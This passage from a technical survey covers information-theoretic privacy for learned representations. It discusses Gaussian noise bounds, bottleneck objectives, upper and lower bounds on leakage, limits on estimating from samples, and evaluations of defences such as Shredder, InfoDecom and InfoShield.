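The derivation does not depend on how the network computes f. *PAC Privacy* (2022) therefore treats the computation as a black box and automatically chooses Gaussian noise to cap the leakage. If the defender knows the signal's variances or can limit them, the bound also guarantees a maximum leakage about any attribute under any attack.

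Guaranteeing that a representation reveals little takes a lot of noise. With 128 coordinates and noise as strong as the signal, s is 1 and the bound is 64 bits, while 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Lowering the bound to 1 bit requires an s of about 0.011, so the noise in each coordinate must have more than nine times the signal's standard deviation.

The 64-bit bound at σ² = 1 assumes that the signal's variance is spread evenly over all 128 dimensions. If the same total variance lies along a single direction, the bound falls to ½·log₂ 129, or 3.5 bits. The defender can also shape the noise to fit the signal. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, restate a result from the PAC Privacy work that noise with total variance (Σⱼ √λⱼ)², where λⱼ is the signal's variance along direction j, is enough to hold the leakage to half a nat, or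 0.72 bits. The total noise variance is 16,384 for 128 directions with variance 1 each, compared with 128 for one direction with variance 128.

Zhang and Vorobeychik also prove that the bound is exact only if Z is Gaussian. If S is a fair bit sent as +10 or −10 with σ² = 1, the formula gives 3.3 bits, although S contains only one bit of information. A defender who relies on the formula may therefore add much more noise than necessary.

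### Aiming the noise

The channel bound limits all information alike, including what the label needs. A strong data processing inequality describes how much a given channel shrinks whatever passes through it. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, study the smallest factor η for which

I(A;Z) ≤ η·I(A;S)

for every A that reaches Z only through S. Ordinary data processing guarantees only η = 1. For a bit that the channel flips with probability δ, the factor is (1 − 2δ)², so flipping 25% of the time leaves at most a quarter of the information. The factor describes the worst case, which arises when S holds very little about A. Calmon, Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels*, give the exact curve, and according to it a full bit shrinks to 0.189 bits, not 0.25.

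In the worked example, where A agrees with the label 75% of the time, releasing Z = (Y, A) gives an excess leakage of 0.811 bits. Now let the defender release Y unchanged and flip A with probability 25%. The flipped bit disagrees with Y with probability 0.25·0.75 + 0.75·0.25 = 0.375, so

I(A;Z|Y) = h(0.375) − h(0.25) = 0.954 − 0.811 = 0.143 bits

The strong data processing inequality gives an upper bound of 0.25·0.811 = 0.203 bits. The total leakage is now 0.332 bits, including 0.189 bits that the label makes unavoidable, and the representation still determines Y exactly.

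As with the two coins, the placement of the noise matters. Flipping both bits independently gives the same excess leakage but also corrupts the label.

| Chance of a flip | Excess leakage, either design | Strong data processing limit | I(Y;Z), only A flipped | I(Y;Z), both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1 | 1 |
| 11% | 0.387 | 0.494 | 1 | 0.545 |
| 25% | 0.143 | 0.203 | 1 | 0.223 |
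| 40% | 0.022 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.036 |

At a flip rate of 25%, uniform noise destroys more than three quarters of the information about the label and provides no more privacy than aimed noise.

Gaussian noise has no such factor if the defender limits only the signal's average power. Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, show that η is then typically 1, although some information is still lost. Calmon and colleagues use rare, large signals to show how little the loss can be. To adapt their construction to privacy, suppose one patient in a hundred has some condition, and the network outputs 10 for those patients and 0 for everyone else. The average squared signal is 1, and with σ² = 1 the channel bound is about half a bit. An attacker who uses a threshold of 5 misclassifies fewer than one patient in a million. The condition has an entropy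 of 0.081 bits, so the network can reveal nearly all of it while staying far below the half-bit bound.

Capping the size of the signal restores a factor. If S is a single number between −r and r and the noise has variance 1, Calmon and colleagues bound the factor by 1 − 2Q(r), where Q(r) is the chance that a standard Gaussian exceeds r. For r = 1, the bound is about 0.68.

The shape of the noise also affects how much information it removes. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to a bit hides nothing, because the sum is below 1 when the bit is 0 and above 1 when it is 1. Calmon and colleagues prove that additive noise strictly reduces information only if its distribution overlaps with every shifted copy of itself, as a Gaussian does.

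### Letting training choose what to blur

A defender who can't tell which coordinates hold A can add equal noise to every coordinate and train the encoder, which computes the signal, to represent the label with large values and everything else with small ones. For example, if the encoder outputs +10 or −10 for the label and +0.1 or −0.1 for A, and the defender adds noise of variance 1 to both, the label can still be recovered almost perfectly, while the excess leakage is at most ½·log₂ 1.01, or 0.007 bits.

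The same calculation works for any number of coordinates, because the channel bound holds separately among inputs that share a label. I(X;Z|Y) is at most the average over labels of

Σⱼ ½·log₂(1 + λⱼ,ᵧ/σ²)

where λⱼ,ᵧ are the signal's variances within class y. The distance between classes doesn't appear. With 128 coordinates, a within-class variance of about 1.1% of the noise variance holds the excess leakage about every attribute to 1 bit, however far apart the classes are. This is the best case for the claim that noise removes only the excess, and it turns the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues observed into something useful. Once noise is present, inputs that lie close together really do become hard to tell apart.

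Ordinary training doesn't produce clusters this tight, as shown by the gender features that also revealed race. The variances also have to be measured on the people the defender wants to protect, because a group that was rare in the training data may lie far from its class centre, and an average over everyone can hide that.

Networks can tolerate some noise applied at the same level throughout. Goldfeld and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers with Gaussian noise in every hidden layer. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the classifiers made 51 validation errors, compared with 50 without noise. They made 86 errors at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. These figures measure the effect of noise on accuracy, but how much protection a given amount provides depends on the spread of the signal.

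*Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection* (Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi, 2021) instead trains a small network to adapt the noise to each picture. The network runs on the user's device and outputs a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each pixel xᵢ. The device then sends wᵢ·xᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)·vᵢ, where vᵢ is standard Gaussian noise. An earlier method, Cloak, used the same noise distribution for every picture, which is poorly suited to tasks such as smile detection because the mouth isn't always in the same place. Training rewards accuracy on the label and high entropy in the added noise, so the designer doesn't have to name a private attribute. In the best case, accuracy on a sensitive attribute dropped by 48.5%, while accuracy on the main task dropped by less than 1%.

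That number was measured with particular attackers, and a good training score doesn't limit how much the noisy picture reveals about the original either. Kariyappa and colleagues start from I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), where Z is the noisy picture, but their training score leaves out H(Z). The pattern of noise also depends on the picture. If the device leaves the region around the mouth clean, the position of that region reveals how the person is holding their head, even if every other pixel is pure noise.

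### Louder signals and missing noise

Noise of fixed strength does not limit the information in a representation if training can amplify the signal. Multiplying the 128-coordinate signal by 10 multiplies s by 100 and raises the bound from 64 bits to 426. Saxe and colleagues describe a two-layer linear network in which the first weight grows by some factor and the second shrinks by the same factor. The noiseless output is unchanged, but the information in a noisy middle layer increases. When the noise is actually part of the network, increasing the first weight also makes the final prediction less noisy, so training for accuracy favors increasing it.

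The defender can prevent this by capping the length of S at some value r, shrinking any longer vector to fit. The total variance is then at most r², so the channel bound is at most r²/(2σ²) nats for any number of coordinates. Guaranteeing at most 1 bit requires σ of about 0.85r. The defender can instead penalise a computable upper bound on I(X;Z) during training, which discourages large signals without forbidding them.

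Noise also protects only the representations computed after it is added, not those in earlier layers. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is part of the network from noise added only to measure information. When noise is added only for measurement, the result describes a hypothetical noisy copy of the network, and the deployed network can leak far more information.

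Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and engineers normally disable it in deployment. Even if they leave it on, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, prove that I(X;Z) stays infinite for continuous inputs, under the conditions of Amjad and Geiger's theorem, unless the dropout blocks all information. This is because the neurons that remain on still output exact values. Multiplying each output by continuous noise, such as a Gaussian factor centred on 1, makes the information finite under mild conditions. Randomly deleting links in a graph is also discrete noise, but it can hide part of the private variable because that variable is itself a pattern of zeros and ones.

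### Repeated releases

Every guarantee so far concerns a single release. If an attacker obtains k representations of the same input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, averaging them divides the noise variance by k and so multiplies s by k:

I(X;Z₁,…,Zₖ) ≤ (d/2)·log₂(1 + k·s)

For the 128-coordinate representation whose noise limits one release to 1 bit, the bound rises to 9.5 bits after ten releases and 68 bits after a hundred. In the running example, an attacker who takes the majority of nine independently flipped copies of A is wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 25% for one copy.

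The defender can store the noisy vector and return it whenever the same input is submitted again. This prevents an attacker from averaging out the noise over identical queries, but not over ten different photographs of one person, because each photograph gets new noise while attributes such as race or a chronic illness stay the same.

A leakage budget is the more general remedy, but it needs care because several releases together can leak more about A than the sum of what they leak separately. If the input X consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, then B and A xor B each reveal nothing about A, but releasing both reveals it completely, as in the earlier xor example. For information about the whole input, the sum is an upper limit as long as each release uses fresh noise. In this example, that sum is 2 bits.

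The chain rule also gives an exact sum for any secret, provided each term is conditioned on all earlier releases. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) applies this to a service that answers many queries about one fixed secret. Its method recalibrates the noise after every answer to account for what an attacker could already have inferred, so the budgets of the separate answers add up linearly. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that earlier results of this kind either assumed queries chosen in advance or a new secret each time, or gave bounds that grew with the square of the number of queries.

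*SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the same accounting to databases. For a budget of B nats per released value, it sets the noise variance to the value's variance divided by 2B, so c released values leak at most c·B nats. With B = 0.01, the noise has 50 times the variance of the value, and a hundred released values leak at most one nat.

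## Training objectives and estimates: which numbers are upper bounds

Added noise hides the information that the encoder represents weakly, so the protection depends on which information training weakens. Defenders usually write the training objective in terms of mutual information, but nobody can compute that exactly for a large network on real data, so training minimises a proxy. Some proxies are upper bounds on the leakage, but others can fall to zero while the leakage remains unchanged.

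### Four objectives in one notation

For each row of the table, the goal of training is to find the random map from X to Z that minimizes the expression. The Greek letters are weights that the designer sets.

| Objective | Expression to minimise | What it penalises | Must the designer name A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z) | Everything Z reveals about the input | No |
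| Conditional entropy bottleneck | I(X;Z\|Y) − γ·I(Y;Z) | What Z reveals about the input beyond the label | No |
| Privacy funnel | I(A;Z) − λ·I(X;Z) | Total leakage about A | Yes |
| Complexity-leakage-utility bottleneck | κ·I(X;Z) + λ·I(A;Z) − I(Y;Z) | Information about the input, and total leakage about A | Yes |

The privacy funnel has no task label. Asoodeh and Calmon illustrate it with a user who wants to share an image but hide an attribute such as location or emotion. The privacy funnel therefore rewards I(X;Z), which the information bottleneck penalizes. Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues designed the objective in the last row, from *Bottlenecks CLUB* (2022), to include the other three as special cases. For example, setting λ to zero gives the information bottleneck. Setting κ to zero and treating the whole input as the label gives the privacy funnel.

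None of the four objectives includes the excess leakage I(A;Z|Y). The two that ignore A can still limit it, because I(X;Z|Y) is an upper bound on the excess for every A. The privacy funnel does not limit it. In the running example, where A agrees with Y 75% of the time, let Z record only whether A and Y disagree. This Z is independent of A, and no other representation independent of A holds more than 0.811 bits about the input, so Z is an optimal solution to the funnel with zero leakage. But Z reveals nothing about the label, and anyone who knows the label can use Z to work out A exactly. For any β above 1, the information bottleneck instead leads to Z = Y, which has no excess leakage.

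The combined objective can rule out the useless solution, but it also penalizes leakage that is unavoidable when Z reveals the label. In the running example, releasing Z = Y gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.189·λ. If κ is zero and λ is above about 5.3, a constant Z scores better than the label.

Concept erasure, which edits a pretrained model's vectors to remove one attribute, often aims for the zero-leakage end of the funnel. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that produces Z and a decoder that rebuilds X from Z and A together. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of A, then Z holds H(X|A) bits about the input, the most that any deterministic representation independent of A can hold. The disagreement bit in the running example meets both conditions, so meeting them doesn't protect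 A from an attacker who has the label.

### An upper bound from the encoder's own noise

A defender who adds the noise knows e(z|x), the exact distribution of Z for each input. They can then choose any reference density m(z) and compute what Fischer calls the rate:

R = E[log₂ (e(z|x) / m(z))]

This is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's output for one input and the reference. Atashin and colleagues write out how far it is from the mutual information:

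R = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖m(z))

Here p(z) is the true distribution of Z over all inputs. The divergence can't be negative, so R is an upper bound on I(X;Z) for every choice of m. The bound is loose when m is a poor match for p(z).

The upper bound can be very loose. When a fair random bit is sent as +10 or −10 with noise of variance 1, I(X;Z) is almost exactly 1 bit.

- With a standard Gaussian as the reference, the rate is 72 bits.
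- With a Gaussian of variance 101, which matches the overall spread of Z, it is 3.3 bits, the same as the channel bound.
- With an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians centred on +10 and −10, it is 1 bit.

The standard Gaussian is a common default reference because it gives a simple formula. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) criticise it in *CLUB* for badly biasing the estimate. A designer can learn a more flexible reference instead, but this takes more computation.

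### A computable certificate for the excess

The rate becomes a limit on the excess leakage through the all-attributes bound and Fischer's identity:

I(A;Z|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)

The rate bounds I(X;Z) from above. I(Y;Z) has a minus sign, so it needs a lower bound, which any classifier c(y|z) can supply. Let CE be the classifier's cross-entropy, the average of log₂(1/c(y|z)) for the correct label. It is never below H(Y|Z), so I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − CE. Putting the two together gives

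I(A;Z|Y) ≤ R − H(Y) + CE

The defender can compute every term on the right-hand side without knowing A. The result is a certified upper bound for any attacker and any attribute related to Z only through the input.

With ten balanced classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. If the cross-entropy is 0.3 bits, a rate of 20 bits certifies only that the excess is at most 20 − 3.32 + 0.3 = 16.98 bits. That says nothing about a binary attribute. Certifying an excess below 1 bit requires a rate below 4.02 bits, and the label alone accounts for at least 3.02 of those. (Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, so the defender has to convert it to bits first.)

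The rate can be high even when Z reveals nothing beyond the label. Suppose the encoder sends each of the ten classes to its own point, at distance 5 from the origin and at right angles to the others, and adds noise of variance 1. Inputs within a class are indistinguishable, so the excess is zero. But the rate against a standard Gaussian is 12.5 nats, or 18 bits, and the certificate is about 14.7 bits.

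Fischer's paper also contains a bound that avoids this problem. It replaces the single reference with one density b(z|y) for each class:

E[log₂ (e(z|x) / b(z|y))] ≥ I(X;Z|Y)

In the ten-class example, the left side is zero if each b(z|y) is a Gaussian centred on its class's point. If the defender uses the mixture of the class densities as m, and Bayes' rule on those densities as the classifier, the other certificate, R − H(Y) + CE, equals the left side. The class-density version is usually better to report because it needs neither a separate classifier nor an estimate of H(Y).

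All of these expectations are over the data distribution, and a defender has only a finite test set. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the standard error bar for an average of n values that lie between 0 and F:

± F·√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The error bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the defender didn't use the test records to fit the encoder or the class densities. It has been applied to cross-entropy, but it works equally well for the average divergence from the class densities. Capping the length of the signal limits how much any person can contribute to F bits. If F is 40, 10,000 test records give an error of ±0.54 bits at 95% confidence. A measured value of 0.4 bits would then be low enough to certify an excess below 1 bit, but 0.6 bits wouldn't.

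### Adversaries give lower bounds

When the designer can name A, a popular alternative is to train an adversary alongside the encoder. The adversary is a classifier q(a|z) that tries to predict A from Z, and training rewards the encoder for making it fail. Its cross-entropy, CE_A, gives an estimate of the total leakage:

H(A) − CE_A = I(A;Z) − E[D(p(a|z)‖q(a|z))]

The last term measures how far the adversary's predictions are from the best possible ones. It can't be negative, so the left side is a lower bound on I(A;Z). The encoder can reduce this bound by removing information about A or by encoding it in a form this adversary can't decode.

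The second option can occur even when the representation has only two bits. The pair Z = (B, A xor B) from the discussion of repeated releases determines A, but logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, can do no better than predicting 50% every time. Its cross-entropy is one bit, so the estimated leakage is zero.

To estimate the excess leakage, the defender can give the adversary the label as well and subtract the adversary's cross-entropy from H(A|Y). The result is again a lower bound, so it can reveal a leak but can't rule one out.

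Simply maximising the adversary's loss can also lead the encoder to make the adversary confidently wrong, as *CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the adversary is always wrong about a binary attribute A, reversing its answers recovers A every time. *CutClean* therefore penalises an estimate of the mutual information between A and the adversary's output, which is just as high for an adversary that is always wrong as for one that is always right.

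That output is computed from Z, so by the data processing inequality the true value of this quantity is still at most I(A;Z). Their adversaries are also linear, like the one that fails in the two-bit example. Increasing the penalty weight did not reliably weaken the adversary used to compute the estimate. In a set of bird photographs where the private attribute was the background, a weight of 1 reduced the adversary's accuracy from 91% to 69%, but a weight of 1,000 reduced it only to 84%.

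Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, instead train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction, because the adversary's loss doesn't always show whether a prediction is informative. If an attribute has three values and the first is correct, the predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the same loss, but only the second is uninformative. High entropy does not give an upper bound either, because an adversary that has learned nothing also makes high-entropy predictions. Roy and Boddeti treat their training adversary as a proxy for an unknown attacker, and they test each encoder by freezing it and training a new classifier. In a toy problem with four clusters of coloured points, the new classifier recovered the private colour 63% of the time, compared with 70% under the older objective.

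### An upper bound that needs the true density

Cheng and colleagues proposed an estimate called CLUB, for contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which has nothing to do with Razeghi and colleagues' model of the same name. Applied to leakage, it compares how well A predicts the Z that belongs to it with how well it predicts a Z from a random person:

CLUB = E[log₂ p(z|a)] over true pairs − E[log₂ p(z|a)] over shuffled pairs

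CLUB is an upper bound on I(A;Z) when it is computed with the true density p(z|a). For example, if A is a fair bit that the encoder flips 25% of the time to produce Z, CLUB is 0.396 bits and the true leakage, I(A;Z), is 0.189 bits.

But a defender doesn't usually know p(z|a). They know e(z|x), the distribution of Z for one input, and to get p(z|a) they would have to average it over everyone who has attribute a. They can use CLUB as a valid upper bound on I(X;Z), but with Gaussian noise it is at least twice the channel bound. For 128 coordinates with noise as strong as the signal, CLUB gives 185 bits and the channel bound gives 64.

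For A, people usually train a network q(z|a) to approximate the true density, and Cheng and colleagues note that the result is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If the network fails to learn any connection between A and Z, so that q ignores a, the averages over true and shuffled pairs are identical and the estimate is zero, however much Z reveals about A. A weak adversary can also miss this leakage.

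Cheng and colleagues prove that the learned estimate either remains an upper bound or is wrong by less than ε, where ε is an upper bound on the divergence between the true density and q. But the defender can't check ε without knowing the true density. If q ignores a and matches the overall distribution of Z, the divergence equals I(A;Z), so the theorem allows an error as large as the leakage.

### Kernel scores don't measure bits

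The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures dependence in a different way. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. HSIC compares the similarities between people's vectors with the similarities between their attributes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use it as a training penalty and estimate it from n people as

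(1/n²)·trace(KHLH)

K is the matrix of similarities between vectors, L is the matrix of similarities between attributes, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. For characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, the true HSIC, like mutual information, is zero exactly when Z and A are independent.

When HSIC is nonzero, its size can be a poor guide to mutual information. Simai and colleagues explain that relabelling or rescaling Z reversibly leaves mutual information unchanged, while HSIC depends on the kernel and its width. Let A be a fair bit that determines, without noise, whether Z is +10 or −10. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on Z, and a kernel on A that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, HSIC is 0.25. Shrinking Z to +0.01 or −0.01 reduces HSIC to 0.00005. The leakage is 1 bit in both cases, because an attacker can undo the shrinking by multiplying Z by 1,000.

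Centred kernel alignment (CKA) divides HSIC by a measure of each variable's spread, which removes this effect of overall scale but doesn't convert the score into bits. If Z contains A as ±0.01 and an unrelated coin toss as ±10, CKA with a linear kernel is about one millionth, although Z still determines A. A small HSIC or CKA is reasonable evidence that Z reveals little about A only when the encoder can't have encoded A in a coordinate with small values, and training to minimise the score favours encoders that do this.

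### How much samples can show

All these scores come from finite samples, and McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on one kind of estimate. Their result covers any method that gives a lower bound on mutual information and is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution. Given N ≥ 50 samples from any distribution, the bound it gives is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For a million samples, this limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits, even if the true mutual information is thousands of bits.

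A related limit of ln N applies to any reliable lower bound on KL divergence estimated from N samples. The proof considers a method that estimates the divergence from a known distribution P to a distribution Q that it can only sample. Suppose we replace 1/N of Q with P. The divergence from P to this mixture is at most ln N, but N samples from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of containing nothing from the added part. The method therefore often can't tell the mixture from Q, so if its lower bound must be reliable for the mixture too, it can't report more than ln N for Q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) notes that a reliable lower bound on mutual information needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information. Confirming 33 bits would take about 8.6 billion samples.

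The limit is irrelevant for a binary attribute, which can leak at most 1 bit, but it matters for I(X;Z) and for the links of a graph, where the true value may be hundreds of bits. McAllester and Stratos tested several estimators on pairs of 128-coordinate Gaussian vectors with 106.3 nats of mutual information, using 128 samples per training step. A contrastive estimator gave 4.85 nats, which is ln 128, the most it could give. MINE, a neural estimator, gave 34.6 nats. A defender who took either number as the leakage would greatly underestimate it.

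Their own proposal estimates the entropies H(A) and H(A|Z) separately and subtracts them, which gave 104.2 nats in the same test. It replaces each entropy with a cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on that entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. On shuffled pairs of news articles, where the true value is zero, the method gave −2.38 bits.

Upper bounds on leakage are even more limited when the defender has only samples, because no method that must work for every distribution can certify from samples alone that I(A;Z) is much below H(A). Suppose N people's vectors are all different, as is almost certain when Z is continuous. The data may come from a population in which Z and A are independent, but they fit equally well with one that contains only a huge finite list of vectors, each with a fixed value of A. In the second population Z determines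 A, so I(A;Z) = H(A). If the list is much longer than N², the sample almost never contains the repeated vectors that could distinguish the two populations. The computable certificate avoids this limit because the defender knows the noise distribution instead of inferring it from data.

Newer estimators improve by assuming more about the data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that neural estimates are reliable when a few hidden dimensions account for the whole dependence, the network is flexible enough and the dataset is large enough. In its experiments, estimates were reliable up to about 10 bits, and for 784-pixel images with only about 10,000 samples. The procedure also checks whether the dependence has too many dimensions for a reliable estimate. The procedure is useful for auditing, but an encoder trained to defeat an estimator may not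 confine its leakage to a few easily found dimensions.

*Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) studies recordings from large populations of neurons. Its estimates converge with a modest number of samples under an assumption of conditional independence. If this means the neurons' responses are independent given the stimulus, an encoder that adds independent noise to each coordinate meets the same condition by construction, with X as the stimulus. The method might therefore suit estimates of I(X;Z), but an accurate estimate isn't an upper bound.

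### Attributes that come back after removal

Experiments show that a real attacker can succeed even when the adversary used in training fails. Elazar and Goldberg (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, 2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, using dialect as a proxy. Both races were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, so the information about race appeared to be completely removed.

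They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that neither network had seen. When the main task was predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new classifier recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, down from 71.5% without adversarial training. That accuracy alone is enough to prove a leak of at least 0.05 bits. A likely reason for the new classifier's success is that the encoder was now fixed, whereas the adversary had to adapt to a changing encoder during training. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries reduced the leak, but none removed it.

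Later methods have had the same difficulty. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem, because nonlinear classifiers can still recover attributes after adversarial and kernel-based removal. Akbari and colleagues tested earlier methods, including adversarial training, on short biographies and on tweets from the collection Elazar and Goldberg used. They trained several nonlinear classifiers on each method's output and kept the most accurate. On vectors from a language model fine-tuned for the task, classifier accuracy after even the best earlier method was 12 to 13 percentage points above chance for race in the tweets and 14 points above chance for gender in the biographies.

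Their own method, Obliviator, reduces HSIC in repeated small steps and brought the classifiers close to chance. Simai and colleagues report similar erasure with better accuracy on the main task. Both improve on the methods of 2018, and testing with fresh nonlinear classifiers is a much better audit than using the training adversary's score. But the result is still a lower bound. Simai and colleagues say their guarantee applies to exact independence in the whole population, which training on finite data may not reach.

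Both methods also compute Z without noise, so its exact values may still reveal information that appears erased. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* makes a related criticism of some earlier methods, whose learned functions remain invertible even though training makes them nearly non-invertible. Adding Gaussian noise to the erased vectors would make their rate finite. The defender could then report a certified upper bound on the remaining information, along with a lower bound from the score of the best newly trained classifier.

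## Results for images, speech and language models

Researchers have tested noise and compression defences on photographs, voice recordings and prompts to language models. Most report how well a single attacker performed. To interpret such a score, a reader needs to know what leaves the user's device, whether the noise is still applied when it does, and whether the attacker trained on defended data.

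### Early defences, 2019 to 2021

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, learned noise to add to the output of a trained network's first layers, leaving the network itself unchanged. The device runs those layers, adds the noise and sends the result to the cloud. Computing I(X;Z) at every training step was too slow, so training rewarded large noise values as a proxy for a low signal-to-noise ratio. They estimated that the noise cut I(X;Z) by 74.70% across six image and text networks and reduced accuracy by 1.58%. The 74.70% compares estimates of I(X;Z) with and without the noise. Without the noise, the network is deterministic, so the true I(X;Z) is either infinite or as large as the entropy of the input.

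Shredder's noise is also less random than it looks. During training, Shredder stores 20 Laplace distributions, each with a ranking of the features from the largest noise value to the smallest. For each input, the device picks one distribution, draws new values and assigns them to the features in the stored order. With 10,000 features, most of the sorted values vary between draws by only 1% or 2% of the noise's nominal standard deviation, so an attacker who obtained the 20 distributions and rankings could subtract nearly all of the noise.

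Kariyappa and colleagues, who add adaptive noise to the picture itself, used a tougher test by training a new classifier on the noisy pictures. In one experiment, the task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the attacker tried to identify the digit. With task accuracy at 98%, the attacker was right 48% of the time, compared with 97.8% under the older method, Cloak. The label alone leaves five possible digits, so an attacker guessing from it would be right about 20% of the time. The noisy pictures therefore still revealed a good deal beyond the label. Kariyappa and colleagues expect the service provider to train the noise network, although the network is supposed to protect against the provider. They suggest that users or the open-source community check the network on public data.

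Other early work sought to prevent model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs the input from what the model sends. *VFLAIR-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for language models split between two parties, describes one such method, the mutual information defence. This defence adds a module on the user's side and trains it to reduce the mutual information between the intermediate vector and whatever the user wants to hide. It was designed for images but doesn't depend on the type of network. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) applies the same idea to prompts, using a variational upper bound on the mutual information between the token embeddings and the hidden states sent to the server. Such a bound covers the deployed model only if the device keeps adding the noise that the bound assumes.

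### InfoDecom: features sent to a server

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, defend split inference, which is another name for model partitioning. Their device runs only the first layer of an 18-layer image classifier, so the features it sends still contain most of the picture. The defence has three parts:

- The device converts the image into 64 frequency components, as JPEG compression does, and discards the ten strongest, which carry most of what people see.
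- Training penalises the squared distance between the features of randomly paired images, as a stand-in for I(X;Z).
- The device adds Gaussian noise to the features before sending them.

The average squared distance between random pairs is twice the total variance of the features. If the noise had a fixed strength, lowering this penalty would therefore lower the channel bound. But InfoDecom recalculates the noise from the network, with standard deviation

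σ = det(JᵀJ)^(1/2d) / (e^F · √(2πe))

Here J is the matrix of how strongly each feature responds to each of the d input values. F is the target for FSInfo, a leakage measure that the same researchers introduced in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025). If training halves every feature, the penalty falls by three quarters, but σ also halves, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The penalty can therefore reduce leakage only by shrinking some directions more than others.

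Deng and colleagues define the private information as the recognisable picture rather than an attribute. Their attacker trains a network to rebuild the image, and they measure the network's mean squared error on pixels scaled from −1 to 1. They used a standard attack, though they mention newer ones that cope with defences. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when they removed one part of their method at a time.

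| Version | Task accuracy | Attacker's error |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without discarding frequencies | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| Without the distance penalty | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Turning off the noise lowered the attacker's error by only 2%. It also slightly lowered task accuracy, which removing noise should raise, so differences this small may just be variation between training runs. The clear benefit of discarding frequencies was to accuracy, because the formula calls for stronger noise without that step. When Deng and colleagues discarded 46 of the 64 components, the classifier did no better than chance and the attacker's error was 0.249, three times the error under the standard settings.

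The noise had a clearer effect on photographs of faces. Lowering F from −0.5 to −2 raised the attacker's error from 0.174 to 0.245, while task accuracy fell from 93.0% to 83.7%. InfoDecom had the best trade-off of the five defences compared under the same attack. FSInfo's lower bound on reconstruction error does not limit what the server can infer about an attribute.

### InfoShield: voices in depression screening

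Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfoShield*, screen voice recordings for depression and try to hide the speaker's gender and age. Their encoder computes a mean and a spread for each of 64 coordinates at every moment of the recording. During training it samples from these distributions, and a penalty on the rate limits how much the samples reveal. In use, however, it releases only the means, with no noise added, so the rate doesn't bound what they reveal.

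A second penalty reduces an estimate of the information between the representation and the transcript of what the speaker said. Neither gender nor age appears in it. Wu and colleagues argue that words and voice go together, so removing the words also removes cues about the speaker. Writing T for the transcript, they support this with the inequality

I(A;Z) ≤ I(T;Z) + I(A;T|Z)

This is false in general. Suppose Z is the pitch of the voice, pitch determines gender, and the words give no hint of either. The right side is then zero, but the left side is one bit if both genders are equally common. The last term should be I(A;Z|T), which is what the voice reveals to someone who has already read the transcript. For gender, this is likely to be most of the leak. The estimator is also a form of MINE, which gives a lower bound.

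Wu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new attacker on its output, which made the test sound in one important way. The ± figures below are the spread across five splits of the data. F1 is a score for the depression task that combines missed cases and false alarms, and higher is better.

| What the attacker sees | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy (three groups) | Depression F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
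| Raw sound features | 92.6 ± 4.1% | 55.7 ± 10.8% | – |
| Ordinary encoder | 77.8 ± 4.2% | 43.9 ± 8.8% | 0.834 |
| Rate penalty only | 61.3 ± 17.3% | 45.6 ± 25.4% | 0.770 |
| InfoShield | 55.5 ± 16.9% | 30.3 ± 14.6% | 0.784 |

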